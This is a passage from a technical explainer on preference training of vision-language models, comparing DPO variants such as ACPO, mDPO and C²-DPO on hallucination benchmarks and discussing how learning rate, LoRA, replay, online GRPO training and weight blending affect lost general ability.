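Suppose two answers have ten tokens each, which makes the target 2. If the chosen answer's reward is 0.5 and the rejected answer's is −1, the gap is 1.5, below the target. The formula gives an $\alpha$ of 1.5, which clips to 1, so the loss is plain DPO. If the rejected answer's reward drops to −3, the gap is 3.5 and $\alpha$ becomes 0.5. Training then pushes the rejected answer down half as hard relative to its push on the chosen answer. The experiments used tighter limits of 0.3 and 0.95 on $\alpha$, so training always kept some of the push on the rejected answer.

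The adaptive part probably matters mainly for short answers. Whenever $\alpha$ lies between its limits, $r_w-\alpha r_l$ equals $\tau$, and the gradient includes the factor $1-\sigma(\tau)$. For a pair with 20 tokens in total, this factor is 12%. With 100 tokens, $\tau$ is 10 and the factor is 0.005%, so training on that pair has practically stopped by the time the scaling begins to adapt. Before then, the upper limit reduces the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient by 5%.

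The experiments used InternVL3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. With plain DPO, the chosen answers' average reward rose at first, fell after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected answers' reward ended near −25. With ACPO, the two rewards ended near +10 and −20, so ACPO kept the chosen answers more likely than DPO did. But DPO's final reward of +2 was still above the starting value of zero, which means its chosen answers were, on average, still more likely than before training. The figures in *ACPO* show DPO losing part of an early gain, not the collapse the paper describes.

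The paper compares five other losses on the same data. IPO sets a finite target for the gap. SimPO removes the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Beta-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, and DPO-Shift changes the loss by a fixed amount to protect the chosen answer. Each cell gives the score for 14 billion parameters followed by the score for 8 billion:

| Training | POPE | MMBench, Chinese | RealWorldQA | OCRBench v2, English |
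|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 / 88.8 | 82.0 / 81.2 | 69.0 / 71.2 | 45.6 / 46.4 |
| DPO | 86.9 / 86.9 | 81.6 / 78.0 | 68.6 / 68.2 | 47.9 / 46.2 |
| IPO | 88.7 / 85.6 | 82.0 / 82.0 | 69.0 / 70.0 | 46.0 / 47.7 |
| SimPO | 87.8 / 83.3 | 79.0 / 75.0 | 67.0 / 66.0 | 47.7 / 44.9 |
| Beta-DPO | 87.2 / 80.0 | 82.0 / 74.5 | 70.0 / 66.4 | 47.8 / 44.5 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.0 / 86.9 | 81.0 / 78.0 | 70.0 / 66.8 | 46.7 / 46.1 |
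| ACPO | 89.2 / 89.3 | 81.0 / 81.5 | 70.0 / 71.4 | 48.5 / 48.0 |

RealWorldQA consists of practical questions about photographs, many taken from cars. At 14 billion parameters, ACPO's advantages are small. DPO-Shift comes within 0.3 points of ACPO on POPE and matches it on RealWorldQA, and ACPO's score on the Chinese half of MMBench is slightly below the starting model's. The results are stronger at 8 billion parameters, where ACPO keeps or improves all four scores, while plain DPO lowers the MMBench and RealWorldQA scores by about three points each.

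Instruction following improved more. On MM-IFEval, which tests whether answers about images follow detailed instructions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 48.0 before training, 50.0 with DPO and 57.0 with ACPO. The paper's ablation on the same model suggests that the asymmetric scaling mainly helps on POPE and the length-based target mainly helps on MMBench. Removing the asymmetric scaling lowered POPE from 89.2 to 86.9 but left the overall MMBench score at 83.0. Replacing the length-based target with a fixed one lowered MMBench to 80.8 and POPE to 88.5.

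The comparison ran SimPO and beta-DPO with settings from their original papers, which dealt with text models, so better tuning might close some of the gap. It also used private training data, about 320,000 pairs covering captions, multiple-choice questions, text reading and output formats. This variety may explain why even plain DPO raised the larger model's score for reading text, but nobody outside the company, SenseTime, can check how the losses would compare on other data.

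### Making the image matter

A preference loss can fall even when the model learns nothing from the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed this in *MDPO* by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, with plain DPO on 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. The two models scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have done slightly better.

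Bunny evidently learned much the same thing from the pairs with or without the images, but the test is less decisive than it sounds. Plain DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of 0 to 6, so there was little improvement that the images could have caused. MMHal-Bench also has just 96 questions. The writing styles of the 12 models behind VLFeedback may have given Bunny an easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. The experiment shows only that images can make little difference when training on a real dataset.

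To make the model use the image, Wang and colleagues added a term that keeps the answer fixed and changes the picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(m,q,y_w)-h_\theta(m',q,y_w)\big]\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the original image, $q$ is the question and $m'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the image. If the chosen answer mentions a blue kite, training should make that answer more likely given the full image than given a crop that may not show the kite. The answer has the same words in both cases, so its length and style cannot distinguish them.

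Another term, called an anchor, protects the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\theta(m,q,y_w)-\delta\big),\qquad \delta=0.$$

The mDPO loss adds both terms to the ordinary DPO loss with equal weight. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, with log-ratios of −4 and −14 and $\beta=0.1$, the DPO term improved to 0.313, but the anchor term would have worsened from 0.693 to 0.913. At that point, the anchor term pushes the chosen answer's probability up about 2.2 times as hard as the DPO term does. The anchor does not guarantee a positive reward for the chosen answer, because the sum of the DPO and anchor terms is still lower than at the start, even though that reward is now negative.

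Wang and colleagues trained two models with plain DPO and with mDPO on the same data:

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
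| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

The image term contributed most. On Bunny-3B, DPO plus the image term gave a hallucination rate of 34.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 40.3% for DPO plus the anchor. Using a random unrelated picture as the worse image, instead of the small crop, raised the full method's rate from 27.0% to 40.7%, presumably because the model could recognise such a picture without attending to details.

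These reductions are large, but Bunny's coverage fell by more than eight points, so part of the improvement comes from the model mentioning less. Wang and colleagues ran only the three hallucination tests, so their results cannot show whether mDPO preserves general ability. It is reasonable to expect that attention to the image should also help with charts and signs, but they did not test this.

The image term also departs from DPO's derivation, in which $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both answers respond to the same input. With two different images, the normalising sums differ and do not cancel, so the term is a useful training signal but does not follow from the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes a later method, SymMPO, that avoids this problem by comparing two answers under one image and then under another. It also adds a term that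 links the gap between the answers in one comparison to the gap in the other. If one photograph shows a white shirt and the other a black dress, each description is the chosen answer for one image and the rejected answer for the other, so the text alone cannot identify the chosen answer.

*HII-DPO* (2026) also changes the comparison image, using one in which an object is missing but the surrounding scene still suggests it. This targets the word associations behind many hallucinations more directly than a random crop does. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses altered images to generate the answers. The model writes the chosen answer when given an extra close-up of the region it attends to, and the rejected answer when that region is partly erased. A second set of pairs contrasts answers to clear and noisy images.

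Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs made by editing text teach the model little about vision, because two similar answers produce nearly the same gradients in the parameters that process the image, and these largely cancel. VaPR relies on this cancellation to remove differences in style. The two views are compatible if the words that differ between the answers depend on the image, as "four" and "six" do in a counting question. The objection is stronger if the model can guess the edited word from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues present part of their mathematical argument as heuristic, so it does not establish how often this happens.

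A different 2026 method compares inputs with and without a helpful caption. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, found that adding a correct description of the image to the input barely widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers in models trained with DPO. Let $x$ be the input with the caption, $x'$ the input without it, and $\Delta$ the gap between the log-ratios. Their loss, C²-DPO, is

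$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(x))-\lambda_c\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(x)-\Delta(x')]\big)-\lambda_u\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(x')).$$

The middle term rewards a larger gap when the caption is present. The last term keeps the model from achieving this by getting worse without the caption. Because each $\Delta$ compares two answers to the same input, the normalising sums cancel.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | TextVQA |
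|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7% | 66.8 | 31.0 | 58.2 |
| Plain DPO, no captions | 27.4% | 69.3 | 32.0 | 58.2 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 69.4 | 33.4 | 58.2 |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 69.5 | 33.4 | 58.2 |

ScienceQA consists of school science questions, many with images. Plain DPO lowered the hallucination rate by about 25 points, and adding captions to the training inputs lowered it by another 21.5 points. The further drop from 5.9% to 4.8% could be chance if the test used the usual 300 descriptions. General scores did not fall even with plain DPO, so C²-DPO had no decline to reverse. Results for Qwen2-VL-2B were similar, although its MM-Vet score fell from 49.9 to 48.2 with captions and recovered to 49.1 with C²-DPO. These runs used one epoch, LoRA and a low learning rate, and under those conditions a special loss may not be needed to preserve general ability.

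### Adding a generation loss

Another way to protect the chosen answer is to train the model to write it as well as to prefer it. The developers of InternVL took this approach in 2024 with mixed preference optimisation, which combines three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}},\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

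The weights $w$ set the importance of each term. The quality term applies to each answer separately, pushing the chosen answer's reward above a moving threshold and the rejected answer's reward below it. The generation term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens.

The generation term's gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability stays the same size throughout training, while DPO's shrinks as the gap between the log-ratios grows. For a chosen answer of 100 tokens, with equal weights and $\beta=0.1$, the generation term's gradient is always 0.01 in size. DPO's starts at 0.05 and drops below 0.01 once the gap exceeds 22. The generation term therefore matters most, relative to DPO, late in training, when likelihood displacement tends to appear.

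InternVL's developers applied mixed preference optimisation to their reasoning dataset, MMPR, and reported that InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista rose from 58.3 to 67.0. Because the data targeted reasoning, this gain is evidence that the model learned the intended skill, but not that it kept its other skills. The *ACPO* experiments were well suited to comparing the two approaches because they used InternVL3, but they did not include mixed preference optimisation as a baseline.

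How well a generation loss works depends on the quality of the chosen answers. VaPR's chosen answers harmed Qwen2.5-VL-7B in supervised fine-tuning but not in DPO, so adding a strong generation term to those pairs could cause some of the same damage. A generation loss suits chosen answers that the model wrote itself or that are clearly better than its own. For weaker or differently styled answers, an anchor is safer because its effect weakens as the chosen answer's reward rises.

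### Matching the change to the fault

A short trial with plain DPO can show which of these changes is worth making. The trial should include several values of $\beta$, since Qiu and colleagues' results show that a poor value can make a more elaborate method look better than it is.

| What the trial shows | Change to try | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words lose probability along with the edited ones | Phrase-level loss with a KL term | Too large a KL weight leaves hallucination unchanged |
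| Easy pairs keep widening their gap while hard pairs make little progress | A larger $\beta$, then difficulty weighting | MME and POPE can still fall |
| Chosen answers become less likely on held-out pairs | An anchor or ACPO; a generation term if the chosen answers are good | A generation term also teaches the style of the chosen answers |
| Training without images gives nearly the same results | An image-conditioned term, or pairs whose labels reverse with the image | Coverage can fall, and evidence on general ability is thin |

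For the last row, the developer needs to train a second copy without the images, then compare how well the two copies rank held-out pairs and how they score on the chosen tests. If they perform alike, shortcut features in the pairs are a likely cause, and rebuilding the pairs may help more than changing the loss. Fixing wrong labels may also help more than changing the loss, because a phrase-level loss will train the model on the exact phrase that was changed, even when the "correction" is incorrect.

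Changes can be combined, as mDPO's image and anchor terms are, but each adds a weight to tune. It is best to add them one at a time and keep a tuned plain DPO as the baseline. In Ko and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, that baseline already showed no measurable drop on the three general tests.

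## Limiting drift and recovering lost ability

Ko and colleagues saw no drop in a plain DPO run that made one pass through the data at a low learning rate and trained only small added matrices. A developer can make these choices with any preference pairs and any loss. They can also stop early, mix in ordinary instruction data, train on fresh answers instead of a fixed dataset, or blend the trained model with the original afterward. Most experiments that isolated one of these controls used text models, and many studied supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

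### Learning rate, beta and the number of passes

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the text model Qwen2.5-7B with DPO at two learning rates and two values of $\beta$. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Qwen's answers to a baseline's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The figure was 8.3% before preference training.

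| Weights trained | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$, $\beta=0.01$ | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$, $\beta=0.005$ | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$, $\beta=0.01$ | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$, $\beta=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5% | 46.7% | 31.0% | 9.7% |
| Low-rank adapters, rank 8 | 11.3% | 11.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% |
| Low-rank adapters, rank 128 | 13.5% | 13.5% | 37.3% | 42.5% |

Halving $\beta$ makes almost no difference when all weights train at the lower rate, but it removes nearly all of the gain at the higher rate. With the higher rate and the halved $\beta$, the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, also fell from about 7.2 before preference training to 4.6. Low-rank adapters need the higher rate to learn much, but they too fail if the rate rises further, with a win rate of 0.7% at $2\times10^{-5}$ and $\beta=0.005$. A developer therefore has to retune the learning rate after changing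 $\beta$ or the set of trained weights.

Vision-language runs have used similar learning rates with much larger values of $\beta$. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with low-rank adapters at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and fully fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B at $5\times10^{-7}$, using $\beta=0.2$ for their own method.

Their results for plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B show little sign that a larger $\beta$ weakens the effect on hallucination. Between $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination rose from 43.3% to 45.3%, well within the margin of error. On AMBER, the share fell from 35.7% to 30.8%. The POPE score rose from 84.3 to 85.2, closer to the starting model's 85.8. The model at 0.1 came from a different group's training run, so $\beta$ may not be the only difference between the two models.

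Developers usually train for one pass through the data, but even that can be too much, as it was in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. The DPO loss does not show the resulting decline, so developers have to save the model several times per pass and test each copy for general ability and hallucination.

Choosing the saved copy of a model with the highest score tends to overstate its ability. Suppose eight copies are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.4 points on average. Testing all the copies on the same questions makes the errors in their scores similar, which reduces the bias, but the chosen copy should still be tested on questions that weren't used to choose it.

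### Low-rank adapters and frozen parts

In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the matrix added to each frozen weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin ones:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 8 together have only 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. In Qwen2.5-7B, using rank 8 meant training 19 million parameters instead of 7.3 billion, and Zhu and colleagues report that training time fell from 3 hours 35 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes.

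LoRA restricts weight updates to low rank, but a low-rank update can still greatly reduce a model's general ability. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 14 points on SEED-Bench after plain DPO with rank-32 adapters. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which Qiu and colleagues fully fine-tuned, lost 2.1 points on SEED-Bench and 4.6 on GQA. The two models differ too much for this comparison to show that full fine-tuning is safer.

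Many developers also freeze the image encoder. In its InternVL3 experiments, *ACPO* froze the encoder and the connector to keep the visual representations intact, and trained only the language model, for one pass with 32 pairs per batch. This is a reasonable precaution, since 320,000 preference pairs are few compared with the data that shaped the encoder. However, the paper does not compare the results with those from an unfrozen encoder, and freezing the encoder does not protect abilities that depend on the language model.

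Freezing a model's original weights can do little to protect its abilities. In a text-only experiment, Zhu and colleagues copied the lowest layer of a language model, altered the copy so that it initially had no effect, and placed it in front of the original layers. They then trained only this added layer with DPO. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, the school math test, still fell from 82.2 to 72.7. Changing the input to the first original layer changes what all the later layers compute. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 under the same procedure, so the effect depends heavily on the starting model.

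The choice of layers also affects how well the model learns the preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, training only the bottom layer brought the Arena-Hard win rate to 24.8%, close to the 26.2% from training the whole model, while training only the top layer brought it to 8.2%. Freezing the lower layers to protect the model may therefore prevent it from learning much.

*AWARe* (2026) describes a more selective approach that uses the network's internal activity to decide which weights to freeze. When fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL for medical and driving tasks, the method preserved general ability better than the other fine-tuning methods compared. The tests of general ability included HallusionBench, document reading and science diagrams. Results might differ for preference training on hallucination pairs, because it changes how the model answers more than what it knows.

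### Mixing in ordinary instruction data

Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining data into the training of InstructGPT to limit its losses. The equivalent for DPO is to add a supervised term on ordinary instruction examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}.$$

The weight $\mu$ sets how much the ordinary examples count. The replay term has the same form as the generation loss in mixed preference optimisation, but it trains on the ordinary examples instead of the chosen answers. The ordinary examples can come from any task the developer wants to protect, including chart reading, mathematics and questions without an image.

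In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of replay in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three tasks one after another, ending with TextVQA. A replay ratio of 25% reduced the average drop in score on earlier tasks from 4.4 points to 2.8. But it also lowered the TextVQA score from 67.6 to 64.5, and the average over all three tasks fell slightly, from 70.5 to 69.9.

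Variety alone does not make replay work. The same group trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven datasets at once, ranging from science questions to medical images. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, still fell from 47.5 to 33.2. None of the seven datasets resembled MMLU-Pro, so nothing in the training preserved the ability it tests.

The replay answers also have to be good enough for the model. Replaying LLaVA's original instruction data could harm Qwen2.5-VL-7B much as supervised fine-tuning on it did. A safer option is to have the starting model answer the replay questions and keep only the answers that pass a check. These answers are already likely under the model, so training on them should change it less. The KL term in HALVA applies the same principle to whole probability distributions instead of single answers.

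### Why training on fresh answers may cause less forgetting

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answers. In online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, a reward function scores them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one a weight, called its advantage:

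$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards provide no signal.

Because every answer comes from the current model, this kind of training mostly moves probability among answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a chart question briefly and correctly 30% of the time, correctly in a full sentence 10% of the time, and wrongly 60% of the time. Rewarding only correctness can bring it to 75% brief answers and 25% full sentences, which keeps the original 3 to 1 ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on answers written as full sentences would bring it to 100% full sentences. Both models always answer this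 question correctly, but the first has a KL divergence from the starting model of $\log(1/0.4)=0.92$, and the second has one of $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$. The second model's habit of answering in full sentences could also lower its score on any test that requires a short answer.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to whichever correct solution has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. They then trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, and measured lost ability on six unrelated tests. As the new skill improved, scores on these tests hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.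 They ran GRPO without a KL penalty, so no explicit term kept the model close to its starting point.

One experiment tested what predicts forgetting in a small network that first trained on both digits and pictures of clothes, then learned to tell even digits from odd ones. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, which helps explain why LoRA and freezing protect so unreliably. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

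Their most relevant result for preference training comes from comparing four methods on the chemistry task. A version of SimPO, trained on fixed pairs whose rejected answers came from another model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A simple online method that learned only from the model's correct answers did about as well as GRPO. This suggests that the protection against forgetting comes from sampling fresh answers, not from training against bad ones. However, DPO might cause less forgetting than SimPO did here, because it uses a reference model and SimPO doesn't.

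In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger text models. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task followed by the average drop on the other tasks, in points. A negative drop is an improvement. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic puzzles |
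|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The non-target tasks included refusing unsafe requests, a behaviour that fine-tuning easily erodes. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

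Chen and colleagues also tested how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. When the model generated new answers at the start of each training pass, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This takes much less computation than sampling at every step.

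This result is surprising in one respect, because the training objectives suggest that reinforcement learning should discard more than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model, which penalises the model for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets the model concentrate on one part. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that supervised fine-tuning uses samples from the target, while reinforcement learning uses samples from the model.

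Chen and colleagues examined this in a simulation with bell curves, where the old skill and the new one are separate peaks. A model with a single peak lost slightly more of the old skill with the reinforcement learning objective than with the supervised one (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 means losing all of it). With two peaks, the reinforcement learning objective could move one to the new skill and leave the other almost unchanged, while the supervised objective drew probability away from the old peak. They argue that a language model is more like the second case because it has many skills.

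### Online training of vision-language models

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven image datasets in sequence, then tested it on three benchmarks that were not part of the sequence. The scores below are for prompts that ask the model to reason before answering. RLOO and ReMax are online methods that differ from GRPO mainly in what they compare each reward with.

| Training | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
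|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| GRPO | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 52.2 | 45.2 | 74.2 |
| RLOO | 53.7 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
| ReMax | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |

GRPO and ReMax both train the model on newly generated answers. GRPO preserved all three scores, but ReMax lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12 points, so the choice of online method evidently matters.

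Lai and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is not the main protection, because the model trained with GRPO kept its skills on the seven datasets without it. Keeping a small penalty is still safer, especially for a developer concerned with hallucination. Without it, the POPE score fell by 12.4 points when the model reasoned first, although it rose to 87.6 when the model answered directly. Training also became unstable and needed several restarts.

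Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high as the online methods did, which weakens the comparison between them. It also learned some tasks better, reaching 62.2% on questions about medical images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. Part of GRPO's stability may therefore come from changing the model less.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) separates the effect of the training data from that of the training method. Zhang, Dong and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, on which it initially scored zero. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions alone, solutions with reasoning written by GPT-4o, or correct answers that the model had written during the GRPO run.

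| Test | Before | GRPO | Bare solutions | GPT-4o reasoning | Answers from the GRPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| Locating described objects (RefCOCO) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| OCRBench | 83.4 | 83.4 | 51.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| MMStar | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

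Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the GRPO run avoided most of the damage, which means that much of the benefit came from the answers rather than the training method. The model trained on bare solutions scored zero on MMStar, far below chance, which suggests that it could no longer answer in the required form. Some of the other large falls probably have the same cause. The supervised runs again used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO run, but all three shared it, so it cannot explain the differences among them.

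GRPO took 27,360 training steps to learn the puzzles, while training on the bare solutions took 400. Training on stored answers from the GRPO run took 3,000 steps, but it requires doing the GRPO run first.

*ViSurf* (2025) reports the same pattern on documents and charts. After training on other visual tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning kept their scores on ChartQA and DocVQA, while the scores of models trained with supervised fine-tuning dropped. Adding a reinforcement learning stage after supervised fine-tuning did not prevent the drop.

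### Does this carry over to preference pairs?

Researchers disagree on why online training forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to the small KL divergence, but Chen and colleagues found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence and still kept more of its earlier ability. That paper suggests that supervised fine-tuning overwrites parts of the network that carry out older tasks. Lai and colleagues instead attribute the difference to questions on which all sampled answers earn the same reward, because GRPO does not update the model on these questions while supervised fine-tuning does. The simple online methods that lack this feature also caused little forgetting in the text experiments, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

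Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, either. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base was fine-tuned on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. It then scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science outside its training data. Gemma-3-12B, from a different model family, lost ability on far more tests after fine-tuning on the same answers. How well the answers fit the model again seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

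The least demanding way to apply these findings to a hallucination dataset is to refresh the pairs. At the start of each pass, the current model writes new answers, a judge or a set of detectors ranks them, and DPO trains on the result. RLAIF-V used a similar method, and its released model still lost 7 points on POPE, so fresh pairs alone are not enough. Nearly all the online experiments also rewarded answers that a program could check. A free description of a photograph has no answer key, and if the reward model gives higher scores to cautious or long answers, the trained model will learn those habits however fresh the answers are.

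KL divergence is still a useful warning sign during DPO. A developer can have the starting model answer a few hundred training questions, then track the average of $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over those answers. This estimates the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues found most predictive, and it needs no data from other tasks. A sudden rise is a good reason to run the general tests early.

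### Blending the trained model with the original

If a finished model has lost too much, the developer can move it part of the way back without further training. The simplest method averages the weights:

$$\theta_a=\theta_{\text{ref}}+a\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Weight averaging interpolates linearly between the weights of the starting model ($a=0$) and the trained one ($a=1$). With LoRA, this means multiplying $BA$ by $a$. It produces a single model that needs no extra compute to run. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues found that weight averaging gave text models a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than the other remedies they compared.

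Another method keeps both models and multiplies the reference probabilities by $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\lambda$, then renormalizes. For the optimal model, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $e^{r/\beta}$ up to a constant, so raising it to the power $\lambda$ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the optimum for training with $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer's probability is 73% at $\beta=1$. Choosing $\lambda=0.5$ lowers it to 62%, the same as training with $\beta=2$, and $\lambda=2$ raises it to 88%, the same as $\beta=0.5$.

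Nobody can apply this formula to every possible long answer, so the method works one token at a time. Let $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $z_\theta$ be the scores that the two models give to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The blended model uses

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,z_\theta\big],$$

where softmax converts the scores to probabilities that sum to one. For whole answers, this is only an approximation to retraining with a different $\beta$. It also roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. If training left the image encoder and connector frozen, the two models can at least share the image vectors. For small changes in the weights, the scores change almost linearly, so weight averaging gives similar results at half the cost.

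Zhu and colleagues used output blending with the single added layer described above. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B show how to choose $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Arena-Hard win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| 1 | 45.1% | 72.7 | 70.4 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 65.5 | 69.3 |

Setting $\lambda$ to 2 is worse than setting it to 1.5, which gives a slightly higher win rate and loses less mathematical ability. Up to 1.5, each increase adds less win rate for every point lost on GSM8K. The gain per point lost is 5.0 points from 0 to 0.5, 2.9 from 0.5 to 1, and 1.5 from 1 to 1.5. A developer who would give up one point on GSM8K for at least two points of win rate would stop at 1. One who can accept a loss of at most five points on GSM8K would stop at 0.5, which keeps 60% of the gain at $\lambda=1$ with 47% of the loss.

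If the limit is three points, linear interpolation between the first two rows gives $\lambda\approx0.34$ and a win rate of about 23%, but these are guesses until someone runs the tests at that value. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the margin of error for a difference between two separate samples is about ±3 points, so checking a three-point limit needs a paired comparison or more questions.

The right value of $\lambda$ differs between models. At $\lambda=1.5$, Llama-3.1-8B still scored slightly higher on GSM8K than it had at the start (57.9 against 57.0), while its win rate had risen from 3.6% to 29.8%. Moving that model back toward the original would have reduced its alignment without recovering any mathematical ability.

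Part of Qwen2.5-7B's loss of ability may come from the added layer. On the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, the model scored 7.0 before preference training, 7.8 after ordinary DPO on all its weights, and 6.7 with the added layer at $\lambda=1$. There are no GSM8K scores for the ordinary DPO model, so the table could overstate how much ability ordinary preference training removes.

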